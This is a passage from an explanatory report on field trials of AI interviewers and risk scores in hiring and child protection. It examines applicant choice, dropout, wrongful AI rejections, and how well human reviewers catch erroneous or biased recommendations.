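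In the choice arm, 78% of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI. This does not show that most people prefer talking to a machine, because someone who needed a job quickly had good reason to take the AI interview even if they would have preferred a person. Applicants read on the online booking page that they could schedule an AI interview at their convenience, but would have to fit a human interview around the recruiter's availability. Those who didn't respond in time got a call from the voice agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to choose.

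Applicants who chose the AI scored somewhat lower on the standardised test than those who chose a recruiter. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in English, against 3.37, and 47.5 out of 100 in the analytical part, against 49.8. Some of this gap may reflect who stayed in the process long enough to take the test. Still, an employer who noticed it could start to treat an applicant's choice as a sign of ability.

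Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi examined that possibility in a 2026 follow-up, *Choice as Signal*, which used data from the trial to model three situations. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises them. If the employer ignores applicants' choice of interviewer, applicants pick the one that makes them look better. More of them get hired, including some poor matches, so workers gain and the employer loses. If the employer secretly uses the choice, it hires more accurately and stronger applicants benefit, but weaker ones lose. If applicants know the employer uses their choice, stronger applicants and the employer still gain slightly, while weaker applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

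These results come from a model, and the trial did not randomly vary whether recruiters used applicants' choice of interviewer. They still show how a right to opt out can harm people. In this trial, choosing a human would have helped an applicant's chances on average, and accepting the AI would have hurt them. Elsewhere the effect could be reversed. If applicants with speech impairments or unusual careers ask for a human interviewer more often, an employer may come to treat that request as a warning sign. In either case, the employer would be judging individuals by a small average difference between two groups that largely overlap.

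The trial partly protected online applicants from this, because recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the interviewer or been assigned one. Only about 15% of the online applications that went to a human interviewer came from people who had asked for one, so recruiters could infer little about an applicant from the fact that a human did the interview. Walk-in applicants lacked this protection because the recruiters themselves asked them to choose.

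The protection also disappears if the employer ends the random assignment and offers everybody a choice, because a human interview then reveals that the applicant declined the AI. The employer can avoid this by still sending a random share of those who accept the AI to human interviewers. It can also have a separate team handle bookings and give both types of interview equally early slots. Organisers would have particular reason to take these steps in the EU, where nobody may suffer a disadvantage for refusing a test.

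### Who drops out

Some applicants leave a process they dislike, and when they leave depends partly on when they learn that AI is involved. PSG sent the same invitation to the AI and human arms, without mentioning AI, so applicants in the AI arm learned about Anna only during the call. This probably kept some people who would otherwise have left, but they had to decide on the spot whether to continue. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that participation was about a quarter lower when the researchers disclosed that AI would do the matching. Organisers should still tell applicants early, and include the number who leave in the trial's results.

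The type of interview matters as well. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied asynchronous interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned applicants to an asynchronous interview, a live online interview, or a control group with no interview. The asynchronous interviews were recorded as either audio or video and evaluated by either AI or humans, which made four versions.

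Asynchronous interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, or 53%, compared with the control group. Live interviews reduced it by 17 points, or 20%. These figures imply that about 85% continued without an interview, 68% with a live one and 40% with an asynchronous one. The live group had only 94 people, so its rate is uncertain by roughly 9 points either way, but the gap between the two interview types is much larger. Because the asynchronous figure combines AI and human evaluation, it measures a reaction to recording oneself at least as much as to AI. A long interview may have a similar effect. In *Better Together* (2025), the trial described in the next section, only about 25% of invited applicants completed a 30-to-40-minute AI interview.

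Avery and colleagues found that asynchronous interviews also deterred the most qualified applicants, so an employer that uses them to remove half-hearted applicants may lose strong ones too. In a separate experiment, they showed hypothetical recruitment processes to more than 600 people interested in the jobs. Participants thought that employers invited more candidates to asynchronous interviews, which made their own chances seem worse, and they considered the process less fair. An employer could address the first concern by telling applicants how many people it has invited.

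In the study, women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete an asynchronous interview. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool each assessed the same 1,019 completed interviews. The AI gave women higher scores than the recruiters did, and the share of women on its shortlists was over 10 percentage points higher. Because these results exclude women who left before the scoring began, they can't show on their own whether automation helps more women get jobs. That depends on both completion rates and scoring, so a trial should compare the number of women hired with the number who applied.

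Avery and colleagues also checked applicants' careers on LinkedIn 12 months later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether people had jobs and how senior those jobs were. But having a job shows only that some employer hired the person, not that the person does the work well. The tool is also widely used. If other employers screened the same people with it, a high score could have helped them get hired, and the scores would partly be predicting outcomes they had influenced.

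Avery and colleagues used LinkedIn to follow up 2,646 applicants, including people who had never completed an interview. An employer could use the same method to see how the people it turned away fared elsewhere, if data protection law allows it, but it would miss those without a public profile.

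## A recruitment trial that put an AI interview before the human one

In the call-centre trial, recruiters judged every completed AI interview. An employer can instead let the AI reject some applicants and show recruiters only those who pass. Ada Aka, Emil Palikot, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani tested this arrangement with about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer job at micro1, a recruitment company. Their paper, *Better Together*, compares it with choosing candidates from their résumés.

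micro1 sells the AI interviewer that the trial tested, and Ansari is the company's founder and chief executive. He told a reporter, in VentureBeat's *How micro1's AI interviewer could make tech hiring more efficient and fair*, that employers with too many applications usually pick a random sample to interview. An AI that can interview everybody would, on this argument, give the rest a chance. Yazdani has ties to the company too: Ansari, Yazdani and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems*, list micro1 as an affiliation of both. The company was also the employer in the trial, and it supplied the software that scored résumés on the competing route. It therefore had an interest in the result at nearly every stage, although the final interviewers did not know which route a candidate had taken.

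The reported results differ between publications. In March 2025, the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) gave final-interview pass rates of 53.12% for the AI route and 28.57% for the résumé route. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, gave 54% and 34%. The latest version, which adds a second experiment, reports the same 20-point difference. The figures below on later jobs and recruiters' time come from the July 2025 version.

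### The two routes to the final interview

| Stage | AI route | Résumé route |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | About 26,000 applicants | About 11,000 applicants |
| Extra task for applicants | AI video interview of about 40 minutes | None |
| Automated assessment | 5,560 finished the interview and 286 passed | Software scored each résumé from 0 to 100 |
| Recruiters' choice | 35 of the 286 | 35 of all applicants |
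| Final human interview | 19 passed (54%) | 12 passed (34%) |

The researchers assigned 70% of applicants to the AI route because they expected many to drop out. About three-quarters of those invited did not complete the interview.

To pass, an applicant needed at least a mid-level rating in soft skills and in each of the web-programming skills tested (React, JavaScript and CSS). They also needed two years of relevant experience and an automated estimate of at least a 70% chance that they had not cheated. That is a demanding standard for a junior job, and the experience rule could fail someone who had answered every question well. Employers can usually check experience on a résumé, so applying that rule first would have spared some people the interview.

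Recruiters then removed anyone among the 286 they believed had cheated, for example because the person used another device or kept the camera off, and chose 35 of the rest. According to micro1's summary of *Better Together*, they relied only on the AI's report. The summary also claims that recruiters never knew which route a candidate was on, which is hard to believe, since some were reading AI reports and others résumé scores. The final interviewers, however, had not drawn up the shortlists, and they received each candidate's application materials without being told the route. Candidates who satisfied them got an offer.

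The résumé route also used software, a keyword-based scoring tool. Around 1,400 applicants tied for its top score, so it could not help recruiters choose among them. The trial therefore compares an AI interview with a rather crude résumé filter. The AI interview might have had less of an advantage over a recruiter who had time to read the applications carefully.

### Whether a human could rescue a failed applicant

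The trial's design gave recruiters no way to do this. They chose only from the 286 people who had passed the AI stage, which rejected the other 5,274, or 95% of those who finished the interview, without human review. The trial was therefore automatic for the people rejected and advisory only for the 286, and recruiters could use their judgement only to narrow that list.

Human oversight in this trial started too late to help anyone the AI had wrongly failed, although the World Economic Forum article says that such oversight helps to ensure fairness and reduce bias. Recruiters and interviewers could catch a wrongful acceptance, such as a fluent talker who could not program, but they never saw the people the AI had wrongly refused. On the résumé route, recruiters could still pick someone with a low score, but with 11,000 applications they probably read few of the low-scoring résumés properly.

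Applicants had to meet every condition, so one mistaken rating was enough to end an application. For a check included in the latest version of the study, an outside coder who had not seen the AI's ratings read 60 interview transcripts and judged whether each candidate had shown experience in the three skills. The coder and the AI agreed on all three skills in 54 transcripts. This suggests that the AI usually recognised whether people knew a skill at all. It does not show how often the AI wrongly passed or failed someone, because the comparison reduced the AI's ratings to "experienced" or "not experienced", while passing required a mid-level rating.

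A human check would also have been useful for the 21% of finishers whom the AI rated as unfamiliar with at least one required skill. The researchers treat these ratings as a sign of exaggerated résumés, and some applicants surely did exaggerate. But someone who froze, or misunderstood a question in a second language, could get the same rating, and a recruiter could often tell the difference by watching a few minutes of video.

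Esposito and Ansari (2025), in *How AI-powered recruitment defies expectations about inclusion and transparency*, argue that AI can make rejection feel fairer because it can give every candidate personal feedback. This feedback might help an applicant prepare for another job or spot an error in the assessment. To get an error corrected, they would still need someone at the company who could reopen the application.

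### How much better the AI route's finalists did

On the AI route, 19 of 35 finalists passed, compared with 12 of 35 on the résumé route, a difference of 20 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favour of the résumé route to 43 in favour of the AI route, so chance could explain the gap. Adjusting for measured differences between the finalists raises the estimate to 26 points. The March 2025 figures also show how a few results can change the pass rate in groups this small. The 53.12% rate matches 17 passes out of 32, so some interviews may still have been outstanding then.

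The second experiment makes the result more credible. For each of about 1,100 candidates for four technical roles, researchers randomly determined whether recruiters saw the AI interview report. The pass rate in the final interview was 17.5 percentage points higher for candidates shortlisted with the report than for those shortlisted without it, with a margin of error from about 1 to 34 points. Dropouts cannot explain this gap, because both groups came from the same pool. The report seems to have informed recruiters' choices without limiting whom they could choose. If so, an employer could get much of the benefit without letting the AI reject anyone.

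Neither experiment comes close to the "5x" human interview pass rate that micro1 advertises on its website. In the larger trial, the AI route's pass rate was 1.6 times that of the résumé route.

A higher pass rate also saves interviewers' time. The July 2025 version of *Better Together* reports 44% fewer interviews for each hirable candidate. The raw results imply a smaller reduction, from about 2.9 interviews per success to 1.8, or 37%. The researchers also estimated that recruiters' total workload fell from about 160 hours to 82, assuming a standard routine for reviewing applications in batches. Applicants spent roughly 3,700 hours talking to the AI, more than 45 for each hour that recruiters saved, and nearly all of them were rejected.

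### Why the pass rate leaves out wrongful refusals

The final interviewers never met the 5,274 people whom the AI failed, so the trial has no data on how many of them would have passed a human interview. If 5% would have passed, the AI stage wrongly refused about 260 applicants. If 30% would have passed, it wrongly refused about 1,580. The finalists' pass rate would be 54% in either case.

The researchers fixed the number of finalists at 35 per route, although the AI route had more than twice as many applicants. For every 10,000 people assigned, the AI route produced about 7 successful candidates and the résumé route about 11. By that count the AI route missed more good people, but only because more of them were competing for the same number of interviews. Random assignment therefore does not settle which route was worse at identifying good candidates.

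The researchers could have estimated the wrongful refusals by sending a random sample of the applicants the AI failed to the same interviewers, without telling them which applicants those were. Even 35 extra interviews would have been informative. If 7 of those applicants had passed, for instance, the share of wrongful refusals among everyone the AI failed would probably be between 10% and 36%. The interviews would also have given 35 rejected people a real chance of getting the job.

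### What later jobs reveal about the people who failed

The researchers followed some rejected applicants through LinkedIn. In June 2025, about five months after the applications, they collected 3,457 profiles, covering everyone who had passed the AI interview and a random sample of the other applicants. They checked who had started a new job, not counting freelance work.

Of those who passed the AI interview, 23% had a new job, compared with 18% of the top-scoring applicants on the résumé route. Among the 70 finalists, the share with a new job was 17 percentage points higher for the AI route. The trial itself may partly explain that gap, because candidates who passed the final interview got an offer from micro1, and the measure does not appear to exclude jobs there.

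The comparison most relevant to wrongful refusals is between people who passed the AI interview and people who finished it but failed. The share who found new jobs differed only slightly between the two groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The passing group had only 286 people, so the study could have missed a real difference of about 5 percentage points. Still, other employers seem to have hired the people the AI failed nearly as often as those it passed. If about a fifth of the failed applicants found work, that would be roughly 1,000 people.

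This does not show that the 1,000 refusals were wrong. As in the LinkedIn follow-up by Avery and colleagues, a new job does not show that someone works well, and here it might have nothing to do with programming. Finding one may also depend largely on how hard people were looking. Applicants who never completed the AI interview found new jobs much less often than those who did, and according to the latest version of the study, completing it reflected motivation more than how well someone was likely to perform. Motivation could also account for much of the 5-point advantage over applicants with top résumé scores, who had not had to sit through a 40-minute interview.

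The follow-up therefore fills only part of the gap left by missing outcomes. It covers applicants whom no recruiter saw, and its result gives some reason to doubt that the AI's pass mark separated employable applicants from unemployable ones. Calculating an error rate would require a better measure, such as whether people found and kept developer jobs at a similar level.

### Which applicants the AI route favoured

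The AI route tended to select younger applicants with less experience and fewer advanced qualifications. The researchers ranked applicants on this route by résumé score and then by interview score. The third who rose most between the two rankings averaged 2.7 years' experience, against 5.6 years for the third who fell most. Some of this movement is automatic, because a person at the top of the résumé ranking can only fall. But it fits another result in the latest version. Junior candidates' résumés contain little evidence, so the AI's ratings improved predictions more for them than for others, raising the AUC by 0.18 compared with 0.08.

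Women and experienced applicants were also slightly more likely to leave before finishing the interview. The gap between women and men was about 1.5 percentage points, smaller than the one Avery and colleagues found for recorded interviews. Older applicants with good jobs may have had less reason to spend 40 minutes with an AI for a junior post. An employer filling a senior post would have more to lose from such dropouts.

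### A registered experiment with recruiters making the final review

In *AI Integration in Hiring* (2026), Ali and three colleagues registered an experiment in which a recruiter makes the final decision on each CV. They plan to assign 1,304 applicants to four equal groups, two of which receive training in AI skills before recruitment begins. Within both the trained and the untrained pair, an AI tool assesses one group's CVs before recruiters do, while humans alone review the other's. The design can therefore separate the effect of AI screening from that of training, and show whether trained applicants do especially well when an AI reads their CVs.

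The experiment is under way and has no published results. Its listed intervention dates run from July 2026 to May 2027. The researchers registered it on 18 August, about a month after the listed start, so the registration cannot prove that they fixed their plans before the first applicants entered the trial.

The registered outcomes include CV scores from both human and AI evaluators. If both score the same CVs, the researchers can count the applicants whom the AI rated poorly and a human rated well, which was not possible in the micro1 trial. They will also collect results from remote tests taken early in recruitment. If applicants take these tests before anyone is screened out, the results would give some evidence about those who were later rejected.

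The public registration does not specify whether recruiters see every CV or only those the AI rates highly, and the value of the final review depends on this. If they see only the highly rated CVs, the experiment would repeat the main weakness of the micro1 trial. If they see all of them, recording each override and its reason would show how often recruiters advance an applicant the AI rated poorly and whether that person then does well in the interview.

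Ali and colleagues also plan to track retention and productivity, with performance reviews 3, 6 and 12 months after hiring. This would go well beyond the one-month retention that Jabarian and Henkel measured, although the follow-up covers only people who get the job. The trial is due to end in December 2027, before someone hired in May 2027 would reach the 12-month review. The sample is also small, so the researchers expect to detect only effects of at least 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly 19 percentage points for a pass rate of about a third.

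## Whether reviewers correct a recommendation that is wrong

Showing recruiters every CV protects applicants only if the recruiters override the AI when it is wrong. The number of overrides alone is not enough to tell whether they do. Suppose an AI is wrong about 10 of 100 applicants, and a recruiter overrides 30 recommendations at random. She will correct about 3 errors and replace about 27 good recommendations with bad ones. Even a careful recruiter, who overrides 60% of the wrong recommendations and only 5% of the right ones, corrects 6 errors and adds 4 or 5.

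Organisers need to know how often reviewers override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones. In real hiring and lending, missing outcomes make it hard to tell which outputs were wrong. Several researchers have avoided this problem by constructing the cases themselves, and at one child-protection hotline a computer fault produced the errors.

### How a more accurate AI can lead to less checking

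A reviewer has less reason to check a system that is nearly always right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from the early 2020s, Dell'Acqua modeled this idea mathematically and tested it on 181 professional recruiters.

In the model, an applicant is either good or bad, and p is the share of good applicants. The AI gives each applicant a signal s between 0 and 1, and a number a measures the AI's precision. The probability density of s is a·s^(a−1) for good applicants and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for bad ones. If a is 1, the signal is pure noise. As a grows, good applicants' signals cluster near 1 and bad applicants' signals near 0. A recruiter who sees the signal can work out the chance that the applicant is good:

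P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

She can then follow the signal without effort, or read the file properly, which takes effort C but always reveals the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, reading the file is worthwhile only when the chance lies between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the signal leaves too little doubt to justify the effort.

A more precise AI puts more applicants outside the range. The table applies the model to an invented case in which half the applicants are good and reading a file costs a tenth of the value of a correct decision.

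| Accuracy of the AI alone | Files the recruiter reads | Wrong decisions by the two together |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 10% | 0.7% |

The recruiter makes more wrong decisions with the 85% AI than with the 75% one, because she skips half the files instead of a fifth. Errors fall again only when the AI is so accurate that her reading hardly matters. The model generously assumes that she always finds the truth when she reads a file, and Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a realistic model would drop this assumption.

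Dell'Acqua hired recruiters on a freelance platform to choose candidates for a software job that required strong maths. Each had an hour for 44 applications, or about 80 seconds each. The applications came from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates met the standard. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and only the other 32 counted.

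One group of recruiters worked without AI. The other three groups received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and they knew which accuracy to expect. Recruiters with any AI did better on average than those without it, and those with the perfect AI did best. But recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI. They spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and were less likely to follow the recommendation.

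Experienced recruiters produced most of this advantage, but with the perfect AI they did worse than inexperienced colleagues because they overrode its correct recommendations.

The weaker AI's advantage was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that included recruiters' confidence. On a count of right and wrong decisions, which matters more to an applicant, the difference could have been due to chance. So the experiment gives good evidence that recruiters check less when the AI is better, and weaker evidence that this makes their final decisions worse. These results would be a poor reason to buy a less accurate system, since some reviewers will follow its wrong recommendations anyway. Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives and more engaging tasks as other ways to keep reviewers attentive.

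### When no single file reveals the bias

Some wrong recommendations are hard to spot because each one looks reasonable on its own. An AI that prefers White applicants among equally qualified people may never recommend anyone unsuitable, so the unfairness is visible only to someone who compares many recommendations.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested whether people would go along with such a bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) analysed the choices of 528 US participants recruited online. Each participant saw up to four sets of five invented résumés and had four minutes to pick three candidates from each set. In each set, two White candidates and two Black, Hispanic or Asian candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. All were men, and names and memberships of student or cultural associations signalled their race.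 The 16 jobs ranged from housekeeper to nurse practitioner.

The first set came without AI advice. For the others, the researchers simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. Under severe bias, the simulated AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Participants who avoided the unsuitable candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often White candidates were in the majority. The results for high-status jobs were:

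| Simulated recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | Participants chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. For low-status jobs they resisted severe bias a little more, following it about 85% of the time. The researchers had already removed the 345 of 2,300 choices that included the unsuitable candidate, so inattention is not an obvious explanation. They dropped another 429 because of an error in the recommendations shown.

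Rating the AI's recommendations as poor did little to stop participants from moving towards them, especially when the AI strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in hiring helped predict who would resist.

Only an implicit association test, a sorting task that timed how quickly participants linked race with status, seemed to help. Participants who took it before reading the résumés were about 13% more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, in the trade publication HCAMag, overstated this as a 13% drop in bias. The order of the tasks affected choices differently in high- and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The researchers also didn't find that the test made people follow the AI less. An employer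 could try the test as training, but these results are too weak to justify relying on it as a safeguard.

The simulated AI never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment does not show that people would accept an obviously bad candidate on an AI's advice. Participants could treat the recommendation as a harmless tie-breaker, and three sets of recommendations gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A real recruiter working through a queue might be in much the same position. Trial organisers therefore have to compare selection rates between groups themselves, because reviewers may not notice a disparity. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, likewise argued in a University of Washington (2025) announcement that responsibility should not rest only on the people using AI.

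In a study of 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tried to counter the bias by warning reviewers about it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

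The applicants in this experiment were 528 members of the public who had completed a small paid task. For the hiring scenario, they added up numbers for five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

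One group of professionals decided without AI. A second received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but those who received its advice followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI's.

Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more money by following every recommendation, so rejecting the advice so often did not show good judgement. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, which means distrusting automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

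The AI's influence was weak but still changed who got chosen, which shows that reviewers can pass on an AI's bias even when they ignore much of its useful advice. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices. The evidence for this is mixed, because participants' stated preferences affected their choices equally with and without AI. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

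### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

The evidence from real child-protection cases is more encouraging. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool that helps hotline staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. It uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and shows a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal reaches 18, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, although a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate. The county's human services department describes the score as one part of a wider assessment and leaves the decision to its staff (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

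A fault discovered some time after the launch had been distorting some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the data the tool had used during calls with values recalculated later from the records. Some live database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most displayed scores were close to the correct ones, but some differed by more than 12 points.

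The researchers could then compare how workers responded to right and wrong scores. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. When the correct score would not have triggered the label, they overrode it in 43% of cases. They recognised wrong labels better than chance would explain, but they still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases. What the caller reported may have justified some of those investigations.

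Workers were more successful at catching errors when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. A score that is too low can wrongly deny help to a child in danger. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where an error could lead to an unnecessary investigation.

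The workers' decisions also changed after the launch. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after, but the share investigated among cases with the highest removal risk rose from 58% to 71%. Workers used the score for many decisions but departed from it in others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the corrections mainly to other information the workers had. The workers heard the allegation, which the score did not include, and could open the records system, which still held the correct family history. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. Staff who had worked only with the score might have been less able to judge cases without it.

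Records change as a case develops. An investigation may lead staff to identify a different adult as the suspected perpetrator, which can alter the recalculated score. Some of the workers' apparent foresight could therefore come from information that arrived after their decision, although De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have had less effect than the fault did.

The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering why the scores were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its input data, though they might equally have trusted that display and stopped checking the original records. Good overrides can limit the harm from a fault without fixing it. Organisers need to keep the inputs and outputs that reviewers saw and compare them regularly with the source records. The researchers could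 measure the workers' response only because the faulty scores had been stored, as they were impossible to recreate later.

### Whether children were better off

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged workers' decisions mostly against a corrected score, which can also be wrong about a child. A randomised trial can measure whether giving workers a score helps the children. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran one in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Their 2026 paper, *Better Together*, is separate from the micro1 study with the same main title.

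The trial covered 4,681 children. A team of about five social workers discussed each report and agreed on whether to send an investigator. For families in one arm, the team could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for each child, but the system withheld the scores for the other families. Families reported again stayed in the same arm, so the team never saw scores for the control group during the trial.

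The teams used the score but did not simply follow it. They mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Access to the score did not increase the number of investigations, either overall or among high-scoring children. Instead, the teams investigated more of the children who later suffered harm and fewer of those in better health.

The researchers linked the children to hospital records across the state. Injury-related admissions were 21% lower in the group whose workers had the score. A broader index, which combined injuries with other signs of abuse or neglect, was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). That p-value is only just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, and hospital visits are an imperfect measure of maltreatment. Still, this outcome reflects children's health, whereas most studies of overrides measure only whether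 a reviewer agreed with some standard.

The score mainly summarised a family's history with child services and did not include the new allegation. Before the trial, workers practised on cases that the score alone should not decide. A clear allegation of sexual abuse would need an investigation whatever the score, even if the child had no history, but a report that did not describe abuse or neglect would not need one even if the child's score was high. Grimon and Mills suggest that summarising the history in one number let teams concentrate on what had changed for the family. The benefits were greatest in complex cases.

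The effects on racial disparities are less certain. When workers had the score, they investigated low-risk Black children less often, at rates closer to those for other low-risk children, with no clear sign of greater harm. But only 3.6% of the children in the sample were recorded as Black. Gaps in harm by ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, though these changes were not statistically significant.

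The trial had no arm in which the algorithm decided alone, because this was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimated from the trial data that workers with the score would probably have outperformed the algorithm alone, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison between workers with and without the score. They also did not deliberately show anyone a wrong score, so the trial could not measure how many errors the teams caught.

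In another randomised trial, workers' decisions moved closer to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a risk score beside the usual records. Children with the highest scores received more services and foster-care placements, while little changed for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. The fall in reports is a good sign, but removing a child from home is a serious intervention, and the trial does not show that every extra placement was justified. Together, the two trials suggest that a score can help in child protection even though agencies use it differently.

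### What reviewers had to correct with

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some reviewers did better.

| Study | Reviewers | Cases | Useful information the AI lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua | Freelance recruiters | Applications built from survey data | Probably little |
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Invented résumés | None that separated the qualified candidates |
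| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Volunteers in small paid tasks | None |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff | Real reports about children | The allegation and the correct records |
| Grimon and Mills | Teams of social workers | Real reports about children | The allegation and the team's discussion |

The most important difference is probably whether reviewers have information that the AI did not use. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their AI to facts that the professionals also saw, so a professional who disagreed with it could rely only on her own weighting of those facts. The hotline workers could hear a caller describe an injury that the score did not take into account. A hiring trial can create a similar advantage by giving recruiters an interview recording or a work sample that the AI has not scored. Triage nurses often have this advantage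 already because they can see the patient.

Time matters too, but it does not fully explain the results. The Washington participants had less than a minute per résumé, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters had a little over one. Child-protection workers also often decide within minutes, but in Colorado several people shared the work of looking up records and had to agree on a decision. Giving a single recruiter twice as long may help little if she has no additional information to review.

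Real stakes could make reviewers more careful, because a social worker may have to answer for leaving a child in danger, while an online participant loses nothing by following a biased recommendation. But real stakes do not guarantee better decisions. The Wisconsin judge in the bail trial also decided real cases, and seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not lower the judge's error rate.

Holding reviewers responsible only for overriding a recommendation can also discourage them from correcting it. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory investigation but not to accept one. Such a rule discourages careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to follow a wrong flag. A recruiter who has to justify inviting a low-ranked applicant but not rejecting one has a reason to leave the AI's rejections alone. Asking for a short reason in both cases would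 remove that imbalance.

None of these studies randomly varied information, time and responsibility separately, so the relative importance of the three remains uncertain. Some lending trials, described in a later section, did vary reviewers' power to override recommendations.

The order in which recruiters use an AI may also matter. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) provide a useful check on the older experiments by studying gender bias on a real recruitment platform. They compared recruiters who searched a CV database themselves, an AI that matched candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both sexes than the AI's, and results were fairer when recruiters deliberated more.

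Recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates on their own produced the fairest lists, according to the abstract published by NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. They could find people the AI had left out, which recruiters in the micro1 trial could not do for applicants who had failed the AI interview.

This finding differs from that of the Washington experiment, in which participants had to choose from a fixed set of five. It does not show that recruiters spotted particular mistakes, because a list can be balanced between men and women and still omit the best candidates. Recruiters who search further may also differ from those who stop at the AI's suggestions. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company, so a replication on another company's platform would be valuable.

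The rates in the older studies may not apply to today's systems. The Allegheny data end in 2017, the Joint Research Centre's experiment dates from 2023, and both involved statistical models that produced scores or simple grades. The 2025 Washington study confirms that human review can pass on an AI's bias, and the 2026 studies from Colorado and Denmark support giving reviewers information and options beyond the AI's output. None of these studies shows how reviewers respond when an AI gives a fluent argument for a wrong recommendation.

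### Planting errors in invented files

An organiser can measure correction directly by planting wrong outputs in some files and counting how many the reviewers override. The Parliament Magazine published an argument for mandatory tests of human oversight while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. It opens with the 2018 crash in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for her to take over. A realistic test might have shown how little the operator, the car's nominal overseer, could do.

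Planted errors belong in invented files, because a false low score on a real application could lose someone a job, and a false low priority could delay a patient's treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise considered it unethical to create the Allegheny errors in a randomised trial, which is why the accidental fault was so informative.

Planting a wrong score on an invented applicant's file is safer than planting one on a real file, even if the organiser plans to correct the score before the decision takes effect. The correction would have to work every time, and the reviewer might already have formed a poor opinion of the real applicant. In an emergency department, there may be no time to correct the score.

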